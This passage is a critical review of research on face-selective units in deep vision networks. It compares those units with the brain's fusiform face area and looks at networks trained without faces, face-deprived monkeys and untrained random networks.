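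Janini and Cichy then measured responses to 40 kinds of picture in the networks and in the brains of 32 people. The face units' average responses correlated at 0.73 with those of the FFA. The correlation was 0.59 when pictures of faces were left out, so the units and the FFA also rank non-faces in a similar order. The correlation between scene units and the brain's main scene region was higher, at 0.93. The table shows how the face units did on specific comparisons.

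| Comparison | FFA | Face units in the eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Round and angular textures or objects | Prefers round | Prefer round |
| Animals and inanimate objects | Prefers animals | Prefer animals |
| Unrecognisable textures made from pictures of animals and of objects | Prefers those from animals | Prefer those from animals |
| Animal faces and objects | Prefers animal faces | Prefer animal faces |
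| Objects that happen to look like faces and similar objects that do not | Prefers the face-like ones | Prefer the face-like ones |
| Cartoon faces and objects | Prefers cartoon faces | One network prefers cartoon faces, four prefer objects |
| Eyes alone and objects | Prefers eyes | Four networks prefer eyes, three prefer objects |
| Whether category affects the response more than picture size does | Category has more effect | Category in four networks, size in one, no clear difference in three |

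Line drawings keep the layout of a face but remove its shading and skin texture, and most of the networks did not respond more to them than to objects. The generic person detector in InceptionV1 had the same limitation. Pictures of electrical sockets and buildings that look like faces also lack skin, but they did activate the units more than matched objects did. Janini and Cichy conclude that the units are partly tuned to the shape of a face, which seems fair.

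The similarities also show how broadly the units respond. The units respond more to bubbles than to metal gratings, and more to scrambled-looking textures derived from animals than to ones derived from objects. The FFA does the same, so this breadth does not make the units less brain-like. But it does make ablating them more likely to harm the recognition of things that merely look rounded or animal-like.

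### Whether the units are selective in the same way as the brain

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the resemblance to the brain. They tested 35 trained models, including convolutional networks and transformers, with a strict threshold of t > 7 for every comparison in fLoc. All the models had face-, body- and scene-selective units that kept their preferences when tested on the colour pictures from Prince and colleagues.

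They also tested 20 untrained networks (four architectures with five random starts each), and none met the criterion for all three categories. Lowering the threshold to t > 3 produced some selective units, but their preferences did not consistently carry over to the new pictures. This result conflicts with Baek and colleagues' report of face-selective units in untrained networks.

To compare the models with the brain, Dipani and Ratan Murty used the same scans of eight people and the same 515 photographs as Prince and colleagues. They averaged the activity across each person's FFA for each photograph. After correction for noise in the scans, the typical correlation between two people was 0.98. They also averaged the activations of each model's face units and compared those averages with the FFA's. The best model, a transformer trained on images with captions, fell 0.32 short of the correlation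 between people. A model's face units often resembled the FFA less than a human body-selective region did.

The three studies disagree less about the measurements than about how to judge them.

| Study | What was compared with the FFA | Correlation | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and colleagues | Weighted sums of face units, for 515 photographs | 0.58 | 0.32 for a network trained only on faces |
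| Janini and Cichy | Average of the face units, for 40 kinds of picture | 0.73 | 0.985, the reliability of the FFA measurements |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty | Average of the face units, for 515 photographs, corrected for noise | About 0.66 for the best model | 0.98 between two people |

The correlations are not strictly comparable, but they all indicate a substantial but incomplete match. Prince and colleagues emphasise that it is better than the alternatives they tried, while Dipani and Ratan Murty emphasise that it is far worse than the match between two people. Janini and Cichy averaged over many pictures of one kind, which removes differences between individual pictures and tends to make two systems look more alike. Comparing individual photographs is the more demanding test of whether these units respond as the FFA does, and the networks do not pass it.

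Dipani and Ratan Murty also argue that selectivity in networks is fragile. When they replaced fLoc with frames from colour videos, the localizer picked out a very different set of units in the same layer. A list of a network's "face units" therefore partly reflects the pictures used to find them, even when the group as a whole passes a check on new pictures. When they instead chose the units whose responses best matched individual voxels, without using a localizer, the typical gap for faces was still 0.22. An unsuitable localizer therefore does not fully explain the poor match.

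Dipani and Ratan Murty's argument from removing units is weaker. They predicted the FFA's responses from all the units in a layer, then from all except the selective ones. The second prediction was almost as good, so they call the selective units unnecessary. Prince and colleagues found large losses, but they switched units off and left the readout as it was. Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted new weights after the removal, which allowed the remaining units to compensate. Brains have similar redundancy, since researchers can also decode faces from activity outside the face-selective regions.

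They also call the selective units insufficient, because predictions from these units alone were substantially worse. This result is harder to dismiss, since it held even with sparse, positive weights like those Prince and colleagues had used. But predictions from fewer units are often worse whatever the units respond to, and they did not compare the selective units with a random group of the same size.

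The researchers also looked for specific differences between the FFA and the models' face units. They used one person and one model to form hypotheses, then tested them on seven other people, ten other models and new photographs. The difference between responses to human and animal faces was larger in the models' face units than in the FFA. Switching off such units in the self-supervised AlexNet still did a lot of harm to its recognition of dog breeds. About a hundred ImageNet categories are dog breeds, so even a weaker response to dogs can affect many of the labels on which researchers measure the loss in performance.

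## Networks trained on images with the faces removed

Nearly all the trained networks discussed so far were trained on images that included many faces, although none of the images were labelled as faces. To test whether a network needs that exposure to develop face units, researchers have removed the faces from the training images and trained again.

### How many ImageNet photographs show a face

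Yang, Yau and colleagues (*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, 2022) counted the faces in the 1,431,093 photographs in ImageNet's standard 1,000 categories. They ran Amazon's face-detection software on every photograph, then paid online workers to correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 photographs (17% of the total).

Only three of the categories are kinds of people: bridegroom, scuba diver and baseball player. Most of the faces belong to people wearing, playing or riding the labelled object. In 106 categories, more than half of the photographs show a face. Across all categories, the share ranges from 97.5% for "bridegroom" to 0.1% for "rock beauty", a tropical fish.

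| Group of categories | Photographs with a face |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 35.3% |
| Insects | 1.8% |
| Birds | 1.7% |

Yang and colleagues also checked the software's accuracy on 20 categories that they expected to cause trouble. The software alone falsely detected 32 human faces in 50 photographs of gorillas and missed ten faces in 50 photographs of volleyball. The workers' corrections reduced these errors to seven false detections and five missed faces. An experiment that relies on software alone will therefore leave some human faces in the training set and discard some images of animals.

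### What blurring the faces costs

Yang and colleagues wanted to protect the privacy of people in the photographs while keeping the collection useful for training. They trained 15 networks, including AlexNet, on the original photographs, on versions with the faces blurred, and on versions with a grey box over each face. They tested each network on the same kind of image it was trained on.

Blurring lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, and the grey boxes lowered it by 0.9. When the networks had five guesses per photograph, the losses were 0.4 and 0.7 points. Blurring had the largest effect on categories of objects that people hold against the face or wear on it.

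| Category | Share of the object's area covered by faces | Loss of top-five accuracy from blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonica | 29.1% | 8.9 points |
| Mask | 24.8% | 8.7 points |
| Snorkel | 30.5% | 6.0 points |

Blurring a face also blurs the mask on it, so some of these losses would occur even if the network didn't use the face as a clue. Across all 1,000 categories, the loss correlated at 0.46 with how much of the object the faces covered.

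These losses are far smaller than those Prince and colleagues caused by switching off face units, which averaged 53 points in the ten worst-affected categories. The two experiments used different networks, but more importantly, Yang and colleagues trained every network from the start without clear faces, so it could learn to rely on other clues. Face units can matter a great deal to a network that has them, even if it could have learned to do nearly as well without them.

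Changes in single categories need careful interpretation. With blurred faces, accuracy fell by 12.8 percentage points on "Eskimo dog" and rose by 16.9 on "Siberian husky", although few of those photographs contain a person. The two breeds look almost the same, and the retrained networks chose "Siberian husky" more often. The effect disappeared when the networks had five guesses.

The small average loss in accuracy suggests that representing the details of a face does little to help a network predict ImageNet labels. The retrained networks may still have had units for people, since a blurred face is still a pale oval between hair and shoulders, and a grey box is a fairly reliable sign of a person. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and did not examine individual units.

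To test whether the networks could learn about faces later, Yang and colleagues trained eight of them further on 5,000 portraits labelled with attributes such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". Average precision, a score that rewards ranking the correct portraits first, was about 53% for networks first trained on the original photographs, 54% for those first trained on either altered version, and 45% for those that started from random weights. AlexNet was an exception, scoring 55.5% after training on the original photographs but 50.7% after training on the blurred ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks learned only general low-level features from ImageNet and learned face features from the portraits. Because the further training could change every weight, the experiment can't show which features the networks had beforehand.

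### The YouTube network without faces

Le and colleagues had already tried removing all faces in 2012. They ran OpenCV, a free image-processing package, on their YouTube frames, discarded every frame in which it found a face, and trained the network again. The accuracy of the best neuron fell from 81.7% to 72.5%, so it made about 50% more errors.

Le and colleagues point out that the retrained network's score is as low as that of a simple linear filter, which scored 74.0%. The comparison is a little unfair to the retrained network, because they picked the filter, a patch from the original training frames, for its score on faces, and it may well have been a picture of a face. They give no score for patches from the frames that remained after the removal.

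Compared with random weights, which are a better baseline, training on all the frames raised the best neuron's accuracy by 14.7 points, and training without the detected faces raised it by only 5.5. By this measure, about 63% of the gain from training depended on seeing faces. The rest could have come from features that faces share with other things, or from faces that the software missed.

Le and colleagues do not report how many frames they discarded. Nobody ran a control that removed the same number of frames at random, which would have shown how much of the drop came from having less training data. The full set had 10 million frames, so a smaller training set seems unlikely to explain a loss of nine points.

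### AlexNet without faces

In 2021, Xu and colleagues removed faces from ImageNet much more carefully. After a first pass with face-detection software, two people separately checked each photograph for human, monkey or ape faces, including rotated and incomplete ones. The raters also looked for cartoons, artworks and objects with human-like features. The researchers removed a photograph if either rater found any of these, then dropped every category with fewer than 640 photographs left, about half the usual number.

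This left 662,619 training photographs in 736 categories, down from 1,281,167 in 1,000 categories. Xu and colleagues had removed 48% of the training set, although Yang and colleagues later found human faces in only 17% of ImageNet. Part of the difference arose because dropping a whole category also removed its face-free photographs. But 264 categories fell below the cut-off, and Yang and colleagues found only 106 in which more than half of the photographs show a face, so the screening probably also caught many things other than human faces.

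The researchers did not set out to remove the faces of dogs, cats and other non-primate animals. The software may have removed some because it misidentified them as human, but ImageNet has so many animal categories that a great many must have remained. The researchers' term for this network, "face-deprived", therefore means deprived of the faces of humans and other primates.

The deprived AlexNet classified objects in its 736 categories with 57.3% accuracy, close to an ordinary AlexNet's accuracy on all 1,000. Xu and colleagues then looked for face channels in Conv5. A channel qualified if its average activation was significantly higher for faces than for whichever of 204 kinds of object activated it most.

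| | Ordinary AlexNet | Deprived AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Face channels in Conv5 | 4 | 2 |
| Average selective ratio | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Range of selective ratios | 1.43 to 6.66 | 1.22 to 1.36 |
| Average lifetime sparseness (lower is more selective) | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Even the weakest face channel in the ordinary network was more selective than the strongest in the deprived one. At a ratio of 1.29, the next-strongest category activates the channel more than three quarters as strongly as faces do, so few people who watched it respond to a webcam would call it a face detector.

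Xu and colleagues trained five more deprived networks from different random starting weights. Each developed one or two face channels, which also responded more to faces than to tools on pictures from a brain-imaging localizer, so the weak preference is repeatable. But any category might get one or two channels. If the strongest responses of the 256 channels were spread evenly over the 205 categories, an average of 1.25 channels would respond most to each category. Fewer would be expected to count as face channels, because a face channel also had to respond significantly more to faces than to the category with the next-highest response. The paper doesn't report how many channels pass the same test for other categories, such as chairs or bicycles, which would show whether faces were special to the deprived network.

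Another weakness of the comparison is that the ordinary AlexNet was ready-made and had been trained on nearly twice as many photographs and 264 more categories. Some of the difference in selectivity could come from the face-deprived network's smaller and less varied training set. As with the YouTube network, a control network trained with the same amount of material removed at random would have helped.

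### Sorting and naming faces with a trained readout

Xu and colleagues also tested how well a classifier could use the deprived network's activations. They froze the network up to Conv5, replaced the later layers with a new two-layer classifier, and trained the classifier on 70 pictures from each of 205 categories, one of which was faces. They trained another classifier to tell 133 people apart, using 250 photographs of each.

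They repeated both tasks with ResNet-18, a deeper network, after training it on the same face-free photographs.

| Network | Faces correctly sorted as faces | Photographs matched to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AlexNet | 93.9% | 65.9% |
| Deprived AlexNet | 86.5% | 69.3% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 59.8% |
| Deprived ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 65.3% |

The deprived networks did very well on both tasks, since guessing would be correct only about 0.5% of the time on the sorting task and 0.75% on the matching task. Xu and colleagues conclude that a network does not need to see faces to develop the basic functions of face processing.

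The paper describes the gap in the sorting task as numerical, which understates it. The deprived AlexNet's readout missed 13.5% of the faces, more than twice the 6.1% missed by the ordinary AlexNet's readout. With several hundred test pictures, chance variation in the pictures could not plausibly explain this difference. In ResNet-18, the miss rate rose from 4.0% in the ordinary network to 7.1% in the deprived one.

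More surprisingly, both deprived networks were better at telling people apart. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the activations are arranged. In the ordinary AlexNet, different faces produce patterns across Conv5 that are more alike than in the deprived network, and less like the patterns produced by bowling pins. This clustering makes it easier to tell a face from an object but harder to tell one face from another. In the deprived network, faces are more spread out and mixed in with other things, so a classifier has more differences between faces to use.

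The explanation fits both columns of the table, but the evidence that removing faces improves accuracy on the matching task is weak. For AlexNet, the researchers compared accuracy across the 133 people, which shows that these two networks differ, but not how much two networks trained in the same way would differ from each other. The ResNet-18 result goes in the same direction, which helps. The paper reports face channels for the five extra deprived AlexNets but not their accuracy on either task, which would have been better evidence. It also gives no channel counts for ResNet-18, so the replication covers only the readouts.

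It also matters that the readouts were trained on faces, with labels for which pictures were faces or whose face each one was. Each readout had about 177 million weights between the frozen network and its first layer. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network had learned many features for other purposes, and that the readout could select the ones useful for faces. Having features that support a task is much less than being able to do the task alone. Xu and colleagues also did not train the same readouts on a network with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from ImageNet training.

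### The missing inversion effect

People recognise upright faces better than upside-down ones, and the difference is larger than for most other objects. Psychologists usually explain this by saying that people process an upright face as a whole, using the spacing and arrangement of its parts, but rely on the separate parts when the face is upside down.

Xu and colleagues showed the networks 20 faces, both upright and upside down. In the ordinary AlexNet, the two most selective face channels responded more strongly to the upright faces. In the deprived network, there was no significant difference. The effect of inversion differed significantly between the two networks (p = 0.012). The researchers take this as evidence that the deprived network processes faces as it would any other object.

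The test used only 20 faces and measured how strongly two channels responded, whereas the effect in people concerns recognition. Still, a response that doesn't depend on orientation hints that the deprived network's face channels came from something simpler than the layout of a face, such as skin-like texture or a rounded outline. It also makes it less likely that they are dog-face channels that also respond to people. Dogs in photographs are nearly always the right way up too, so a channel tuned to the layout of a dog's eyes and nose should also respond less to an inverted face. Training without any animal images is a more direct check, and other researchers have since done that when testing whether networks can tell people apart.

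Exposure to faces also made the ordinary network's channels more precise. A photograph with a face in it activated fewer of their units, and a smaller part of the image drove the response. When Xu and colleagues used the channels to predict the brain activity of people watching films, the ordinary network's channels did slightly better in the fusiform face area, by 0.023 on a scale where 1 means they account for all the variation. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that experience of faces helps a network to process them as wholes, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that.

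### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Le and colleagues reported that their face neuron's performance fell to that of a crude template, but Xu and colleagues reported that a face module still emerged. The table shows how the experiments differ.

| | Le and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training task | Rebuild video frames, without labels | Name 736 kinds of object |
| How they removed faces | Software alone | Software and two human raters |
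| Animal faces | Stayed, apart from any that the software took for human | Primates removed; others stayed, with the same exception |
| Test of single units | Accuracy of the best neuron | Activation to faces compared with the runner-up category |
| Test of a trained readout on faces | None | Sorting faces from objects and matching people |

The two experiments disagree mostly because they used different measures. Their single-unit results agree fairly well, since selectivity fell steeply in both. In AlexNet, the margin of faces over the next-highest category shrank from 263% to 29%. AlexNet still kept information spread over many units, which a readout could use. Le and colleagues had no such readout for faces, so nobody knows whether their network kept that information too.

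The thoroughness of the screening cannot explain why the 2012 result looks worse. The 2012 software must have left more human faces in the training set than two careful raters did, and leftover faces would tend to strengthen a face neuron.

The training task may well have contributed. To name breeds of dog, a network needs features for eyes, muzzles and head shape, which can be partly reused for people. A network trained only to rebuild video frames doesn't need to tell one head from another. It learns features for whatever is common in the frames, and human faces had just become rare. Cat faces were presumably still common on YouTube, and the original network had a neuron for them, but Le and colleagues don't say what happened to that neuron after the removal. Separating the effect of the task from that of the images would require training networks on both tasks with the same face-free photographs.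 Baek and colleagues also trained on images with fewer faces, but mainly to compare trained networks with untrained ones.

### Monkeys raised without seeing faces

Biologists have run the same kind of experiment on monkeys, and the results also seem to conflict. Sugita (2008, *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for six to 24 months. When he then showed them photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces to other things and could tell individual faces of both species apart. After a month of seeing faces of only one species, they could still tell that species' faces apart but had marked difficulty regaining the ability with the other.

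In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) studied the brains and behaviour of three macaques raised without seeing faces. The researchers wore welders' masks while raising the animals by hand, and kept them behind a curtain where they could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Normally raised macaques develop four or five patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects, and all of the comparison animals had them by 200 days of age. In the face-deprived monkeys, these patches were weak, inconsistent from one scan to the next, or missing.

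The deficit was specific to faces. The monkeys had normal patches for bodies and scenes, and their hand-selective areas were somewhat larger than usual, perhaps because hands were the most important body parts they saw. The cortex where face patches normally form responded to faces, but less than to hands or objects. Unlike Sugita's monkeys, these monkeys did not prefer to look at faces. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a 2024 review, their face regions never became as strong as in other monkeys, even after they had lived among faces.

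Researchers disagree about how to interpret the two studies together. *Face processing in animal models* cites Sugita's monkeys, along with three-week-old macaques that had seen no faces, as evidence for a crude, inborn representation of faces that experience refines. Arcaro, Schade and Livingstone (2019), in *Universal Mechanisms and the Development of the Face Network*, argue instead that face processing develops by the same general rules as the rest of the cortex.

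Xu and colleagues see their network as support for a version of the second view. A network has no genes for faces, so whatever it can do with them must come from general features and from its architecture. The results also resemble those from the monkeys, in that the network's selectivity for faces was weak, as in the monkeys with masked carers, and it could tell faces apart, as Sugita's monkeys could. But the parallel is loose, because the deprived AlexNet's training images included many thousands of dogs and cats, whereas the monkeys had seen no faces of any kind. The AlexNet also could tell faces apart only after a classifier had trained on 250 labelled photographs of each person, while Sugita tested his monkeys before they had seen a real face.

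### Models trained on brain responses without faces

In the newest experiment of this kind, *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, Khosla and Wehbe (2026) trained networks from random weights to predict how the FFA of four people would respond to about 35,000 everyday photographs. The networks received no labels, and each had one output unit for every voxel it had to predict.

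The researchers then used Network Dissection to see what these units responded to. "Head" was by far the best match, as the labels include no separate category for faces. The median overlap score was 0.125, compared with 0.08 for the channels that count as head detectors in an ordinary AlexNet.

Khosla and Wehbe then trained new networks after removing every photograph labelled as containing a person. The median score for heads fell from about 0.13 to about 0.08, but "head" remained the best match for 1,935 units, compared with 2,192 before. The results were similar when they also removed photographs of animals. The deprived network even predicted the FFA's response to new photographs with people slightly better than to those without.

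When the training images contained neither faces nor the animals that complicate the AlexNet result, selectivity fell by about a third and most of the face units survived. This would be the strongest evidence that a network can become selective for faces without seeing any, except that the training signal came from the brains of people who had seen faces all their lives, as Khosla and Wehbe acknowledge. For each photograph of a clock or a plate of food, the network learned how strongly a face-selective region had responded to it. If the FFA responds a little more to round things with dark spots in the middle, the network can learn that rule from clocks and plates, and the rule will then give its highest value for a face.

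The images that the researchers synthesised for the deprived network fit this account, because they show concentric circles, a pattern that earlier studies had found to activate the FFA strongly. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the region works as a filter for general visual patterns that faces happen to match best and that many other things match more weakly.

That conclusion about the brain also explains why removing faces from a training set does less damage than one might expect. The features that make up a face also appear in other pictures, and a network can combine them if it has information about which ones matter. That information came from the FFA in the brain-trained models and from labelled faces in the AlexNet readouts. The face channels in the deprived AlexNet formed without it and were much weaker.

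## Networks with no training at all

A network trained without faces has still learned from hundreds of thousands of other pictures. Baek and colleagues tested untrained AlexNets to find out whether random wiring alone could give a newborn animal's brain some cells that prefer faces before the animal has seen a face.

### A hundred random AlexNets

The researchers drew the weights of all five convolutional layers at random from a bell curve centred on zero, with a width that kept signals about equally strong from layer to layer. They discarded the fully connected layers because they were studying single units and didn't need the network's final output. They made 100 such networks.

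They then showed each network 200 greyscale pictures from each of six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, 250 of the 43,264 units in Conv5 responded significantly more to faces than to every other class, with a standard deviation of 63 between networks. Face units were almost absent from the first two layers (0.008% and 0.047% of units) but made up about half a percent of each of the next three, so a preference for faces apparently requires more than one or two layers of random filtering.

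The number of face units hardly changed when the researchers varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of its original size. This is unsurprising because, ignoring the constant b in each filter, doubling all the weights in a layer only doubles its activations, so each unit's responses to the pictures stay in the same order.

Baek and colleagues also compared the units' selectivity with that of 158 face cells recorded in monkeys. Typical selectivity did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.077), but the overall distributions did (p = 0.0002).

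### Whether 250 units is more than chance

If none of the 43,264 units had any preference, about 43 would still pass a single comparison at p < 0.001 by chance, and half of those would prefer the other class. A face unit had to pass all five comparisons. If a unit's responses followed the same bell curve for all six classes, the expected number of face units per network would be about 0.01. Chance therefore does not explain the 250 units, even though the threshold was not corrected for multiple comparisons.

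Face-responsive units in untrained networks may still be only weakly selective. With 200 pictures per class, a unit counts as face-selective if its average response to faces is at least about a third of a standard deviation higher than its average for each other class (a d′ of 0.33). A unit at this threshold responds more to a random chair than to a random face about 41% of the time. In the 2012 YouTube study, where the non-faces were ordinary photographs, the best neuron with random weights was barely more accurate than always answering "no".

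### Scrambled faces, new faces and preferred pictures

A unit could pass the test because it responds to a local detail, such as an eye or the texture of skin. Baek and colleagues checked for this with scrambled faces, which rearrange a face's parts, and with texforms, which keep the texture of a face but destroy its layout. The face units responded more to intact faces than to scrambled faces or texforms, and they responded no more to those two than to other non-face images.

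The comparison with scrambled faces adds little evidence, because units were counted only if they preferred faces to scrambled faces. The texforms are a better control because they were not used to select the units. The results with them make it unlikely that skin-like texture alone explains the preference.

The units also responded more to faces that had not been used to select them than to non-faces. This held for all four sets of new faces the researchers tried: 50 more from their own collection, 16 from a monkey study, 50 photographs from a public face collection and 50 computer-generated faces.

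To find what the units responded to most strongly, the researchers computed pictures in two ways. In the first, called reverse correlation, they showed the network 2,500 images of blurred bright and dark dots, multiplied each image by the unit's response to it and added up the results. They then placed new dots on top of the sum and repeated the process 100 times. In the second, a program searched the pictures that an image-generating network could produce for the one that drew the strongest response from the unit. Both methods gave face-like pictures for face units. The first is more convincing because the dots contain no faces, whereas the generator had trained on ImageNet and could have supplied some of the face itself.

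The researchers measured how closely each computed picture matched the 200 faces they had used to find the units. Pictures for face units matched better on average than pictures for units that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs, but the groups overlapped a good deal. In the closest comparison for the dot method, a face unit's picture was the better match only about 58% of the time, judging by the reported effect size.

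The face units also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones. Xu and colleagues had found no such difference in their face-deprived AlexNet and linked the effect to experience of faces. If units in a random network show the effect, it doesn't require that experience. The simplest explanation is that the researchers used upright faces to select the units, and turning a picture upside down changes the arrangement of light and dark that the units happen to respond to most.

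### Detecting faces with a trained readout

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the units' activations are enough to tell faces from other things. They trained a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the best boundary between two groups, on 40 faces and 40 non-faces, then tested it on new pictures. A classifier that used one face unit did better than chance, while one that used a single unselective unit did not. A classifier that used 465 face units did about as well as one that used all 43,264 units in the layer.

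The classifier, like the readouts of Xu and colleagues, learned the face-detection task from labelled faces. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in saying that the selectivity "enables the untrained network to perform face-detection tasks".

Face units weren't necessary for detecting faces either. A classifier trained only on units that preferred hands, horns, flowers or chairs did about as well as one trained on face units. The researchers point out that there were very few classes, so a classifier can use units for the other classes to identify a face by elimination.

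The architecture and the readout could likewise account for some of the accuracy that Xu and colleagues reported for their face-deprived networks, although their tasks were much harder than separating faces from five other classes.

### Horns, toilets and daisies

Among the units that Baek and colleagues used for the preferred pictures, more preferred horns (772) than faces (465). Another 107 preferred flowers, 63 preferred chairs and seven preferred hands.

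The researchers then tested the random networks on all 1,000 ImageNet categories and found selective units for 39 of them. One was the gazania, a daisy-like flower, whose units also responded more strongly to whole flowers than to scrambled or texform versions. Categories with many selective units tended to have simpler preferred pictures than categories with few.

Baek and colleagues suspected that a category gets units of its own if its pictures produce similar patterns across Conv5. They measured this with the silhouette index,

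SI = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance from a category's pictures to the centre of that category, and b is the average distance between the centres of different categories. If a is 9 and b is 10, the index is 0.1. A higher index means a tighter, more separate cluster. The index correlated at 0.59 with the number of selective units, and categories scoring below 0.036 had none.

Two of the same researchers found a similar result with household objects. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, used pictures of nine kinds of object, rendered from 3D models and matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. Random AlexNets had an average of 565 units that preferred toilets, 339 that preferred sofas and 294 that preferred monitors. The other six categories, which included beds, chairs and tables, averaged 32. Tightly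 clustered categories again tended to have more units, with a correlation of 0.62.

The toilet units still preferred toilets when the researchers turned the object by 45 degrees, but not by 90. Baek and colleagues had reported that some face units tolerate changes of viewpoint. Random networks evidently provide the same tolerance for toilets, so it need not be a sign of real face processing. Cheon and colleagues traced it to units that add up inputs from several view-specific units in the previous layer.

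### Why a random filter can prefer faces

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose earlier layers summarise every picture as two numbers. Faces look much alike, so every face gives (2, 8). Chairs and hands are more varied, and half of each give (2, 8) and the other half (8, 2).

A unit might happen to subtract the first number from the second and turn negative results into zero. Its activation is 6 for every face. For chairs it is 6 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 3, and the average for hands is also 3, so the unit counts as face-selective. A unit with the opposite weights has an activation of 0 for every face and averages 3 for both chairs and hands, so it isn't selective for any category. Random weights therefore produce many face units and no chair units, although nothing in the network is specific to faces.

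The unit in this example responds to half of the chairs exactly as strongly as to a face. Its preference for faces would disappear if a researcher replaced the chairs with other objects that all gave (2, 8).

In the real experiment, pairs of face pictures had almost no pixel-by-pixel correlation, so what faces have in common must be less direct than the positions of dark and light pixels. This is consistent with the first two layers having almost no face units.

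Monkey face cells may not differ in kind from face-responsive units in untrained networks. Bardon and colleagues found that more face-like natural pictures tended to activate these cells more strongly. But when a program evolved pictures to activate the cells strongly, people rated those pictures as not very face-like. The researchers conclude that the cells are tuned to visual features rather than to faces as a category. A unit in an untrained network may also respond to a visual feature, and the important question is how reliably that feature distinguishes faces from other things.

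In *The Spontaneous Emergence of "A Sense of Beauty" in Untrained Deep Neural Networks*, Shu, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated women's faces and altered them step by step along a direction derived from people's beauty ratings. They found units in untrained AlexNets whose responses varied with the level of beauty but not with the direction the head faced, and they present this as a clue to an innate sense of beauty. But these alterations presumably also change a face's shape, shading and smoothness, and a random filter will respond to some of those changes. Shu and colleagues also used a looser threshold, p < 0.01, which up to about 430 units in Conv5 could pass by chance.

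### What training did to the face units

Baek and colleagues then trained networks on three sets of images to see whether experience would strengthen or weaken the face units. The unit counts appear to be totals for ten networks of each kind.

| Training images | Face units | Selectivity compared with untrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,267 | |
| 500 ImageNet categories with no recognisable faces | 2,452 | Lower |
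| Ordinary ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 3,561 | Lower |
| Ordinary ImageNet plus a category of faces | 3,585 | Higher |

A readout also detected faces better in networks trained with the added faces than in untrained networks, and worse in networks trained on the face-reduced images. The researchers suggest that training with faces prunes the weak face units and sharpens the strong ones. They compare the loss of selectivity after face-reduced training with what happened to the monkeys raised without seeing faces.

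The increase is the least surprising result, because these networks were trained to recognise faces. They had a labelled face category, and its pictures came from the set that the researchers used in the rest of the study, so the training pictures were much the same as those in the test.

The drop after ordinary ImageNet training is harder to explain. It was, if anything, larger than the drop after face-reduced training (0.82 against 0.68, on a scale where 0 means complete overlap between the trained and untrained units and 1 means no overlap). The thousands of unlabelled faces in ImageNet apparently did not reduce the drop. Yet Xu and colleagues found strongly selective face channels in an ordinary AlexNet, and several other groups found robust face units in ImageNet-trained networks.

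Part of the answer may be that Baek and colleagues averaged over every unit that passed their test, which could hide a few very selective units among many weakly selective ones.

Their measure, d′, could also matter, because it divides the difference between the average responses by the spread of the responses. Suppose an untrained unit averages 11 for faces and 10 for other pictures, with a spread of 1. Its d′ is 1, but its response is only 10% higher for faces than for other pictures. A trained unit might average 6 for faces and 1 for other pictures, with a spread of 6 because it responds very strongly to some faces and hardly at all to others. Its d′ is only 0.83, although its average response is six times as large for faces as for other pictures. Training could therefore lower d′ while greatly raising selectivity as measured by the ratio that Xu and colleagues used. Nobody has shown that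 this happened, but it would be easy to check.

There is some evidence that the choice of measure matters more in untrained networks than in trained ones. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four common tests of face selectivity in VGG-16 networks designed to recognise both faces and objects. In a trained network, a face-selectivity index above 0.3 picked out up to 20% of the units in a layer, while d′, a t-test and the rank-based test that Baek and colleagues had used each picked out 3% at most. From the middle layers onwards, the tests' rankings of the units were less similar in an untrained network than in a trained one.

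The number of face units may also depend on the set-up. If the 4,267 untrained units came from ten networks, each network had about 427 on average, well above the 250 in the main experiment.

### Loose and strict criteria

Two of the localizer studies described earlier dispute the claim that untrained networks have face-selective units. Janini and Cichy tested a random ResNet-50, and Dipani and Ratan Murty tested 20 random networks, including AlexNets. Each threshold below is the smallest d′ that passes, calculated from the study's criterion and number of pictures.

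| Study | Categories that faces had to beat | Smallest d′ | Pictures for the second check | Result in untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Hands, horns, flowers, chairs, scrambled faces | 0.33 | New faces | About 250 units per network, which also preferred the new faces |
| Janini and Cichy | Objects, scenes | 0.38 | New faces and new non-faces | Candidate units, whose preference did not carry over |
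| Dipani and Ratan Murty, loose | Bodies, scenes, objects, characters, scrambled pictures | 0.25 | New faces and new non-faces | Some units, whose preference did not consistently carry over |
| Dipani and Ratan Murty, strict | The same | 0.58 | New faces and new non-faces | No network passed for faces, bodies and scenes |

Some of the networks that failed at the strict threshold may have had face units but no body units, because a network failed if it lacked selective units for any one of the three categories. Dipani and Ratan Murty also write that "several" of the untrained networks had no selective units at this threshold, which suggests that others had some.

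Much of the dispute is about what counts as a face-selective unit. All three groups found units in untrained networks that pass a significance test for preferring faces. Baek and colleagues count these as face-selective, while the other two groups also require the preference to hold for a different set of pictures. The stricter definition is more useful for judging whether a unit would pick out faces in general, because the looser one includes units whose preference may hold only for the pictures tested.

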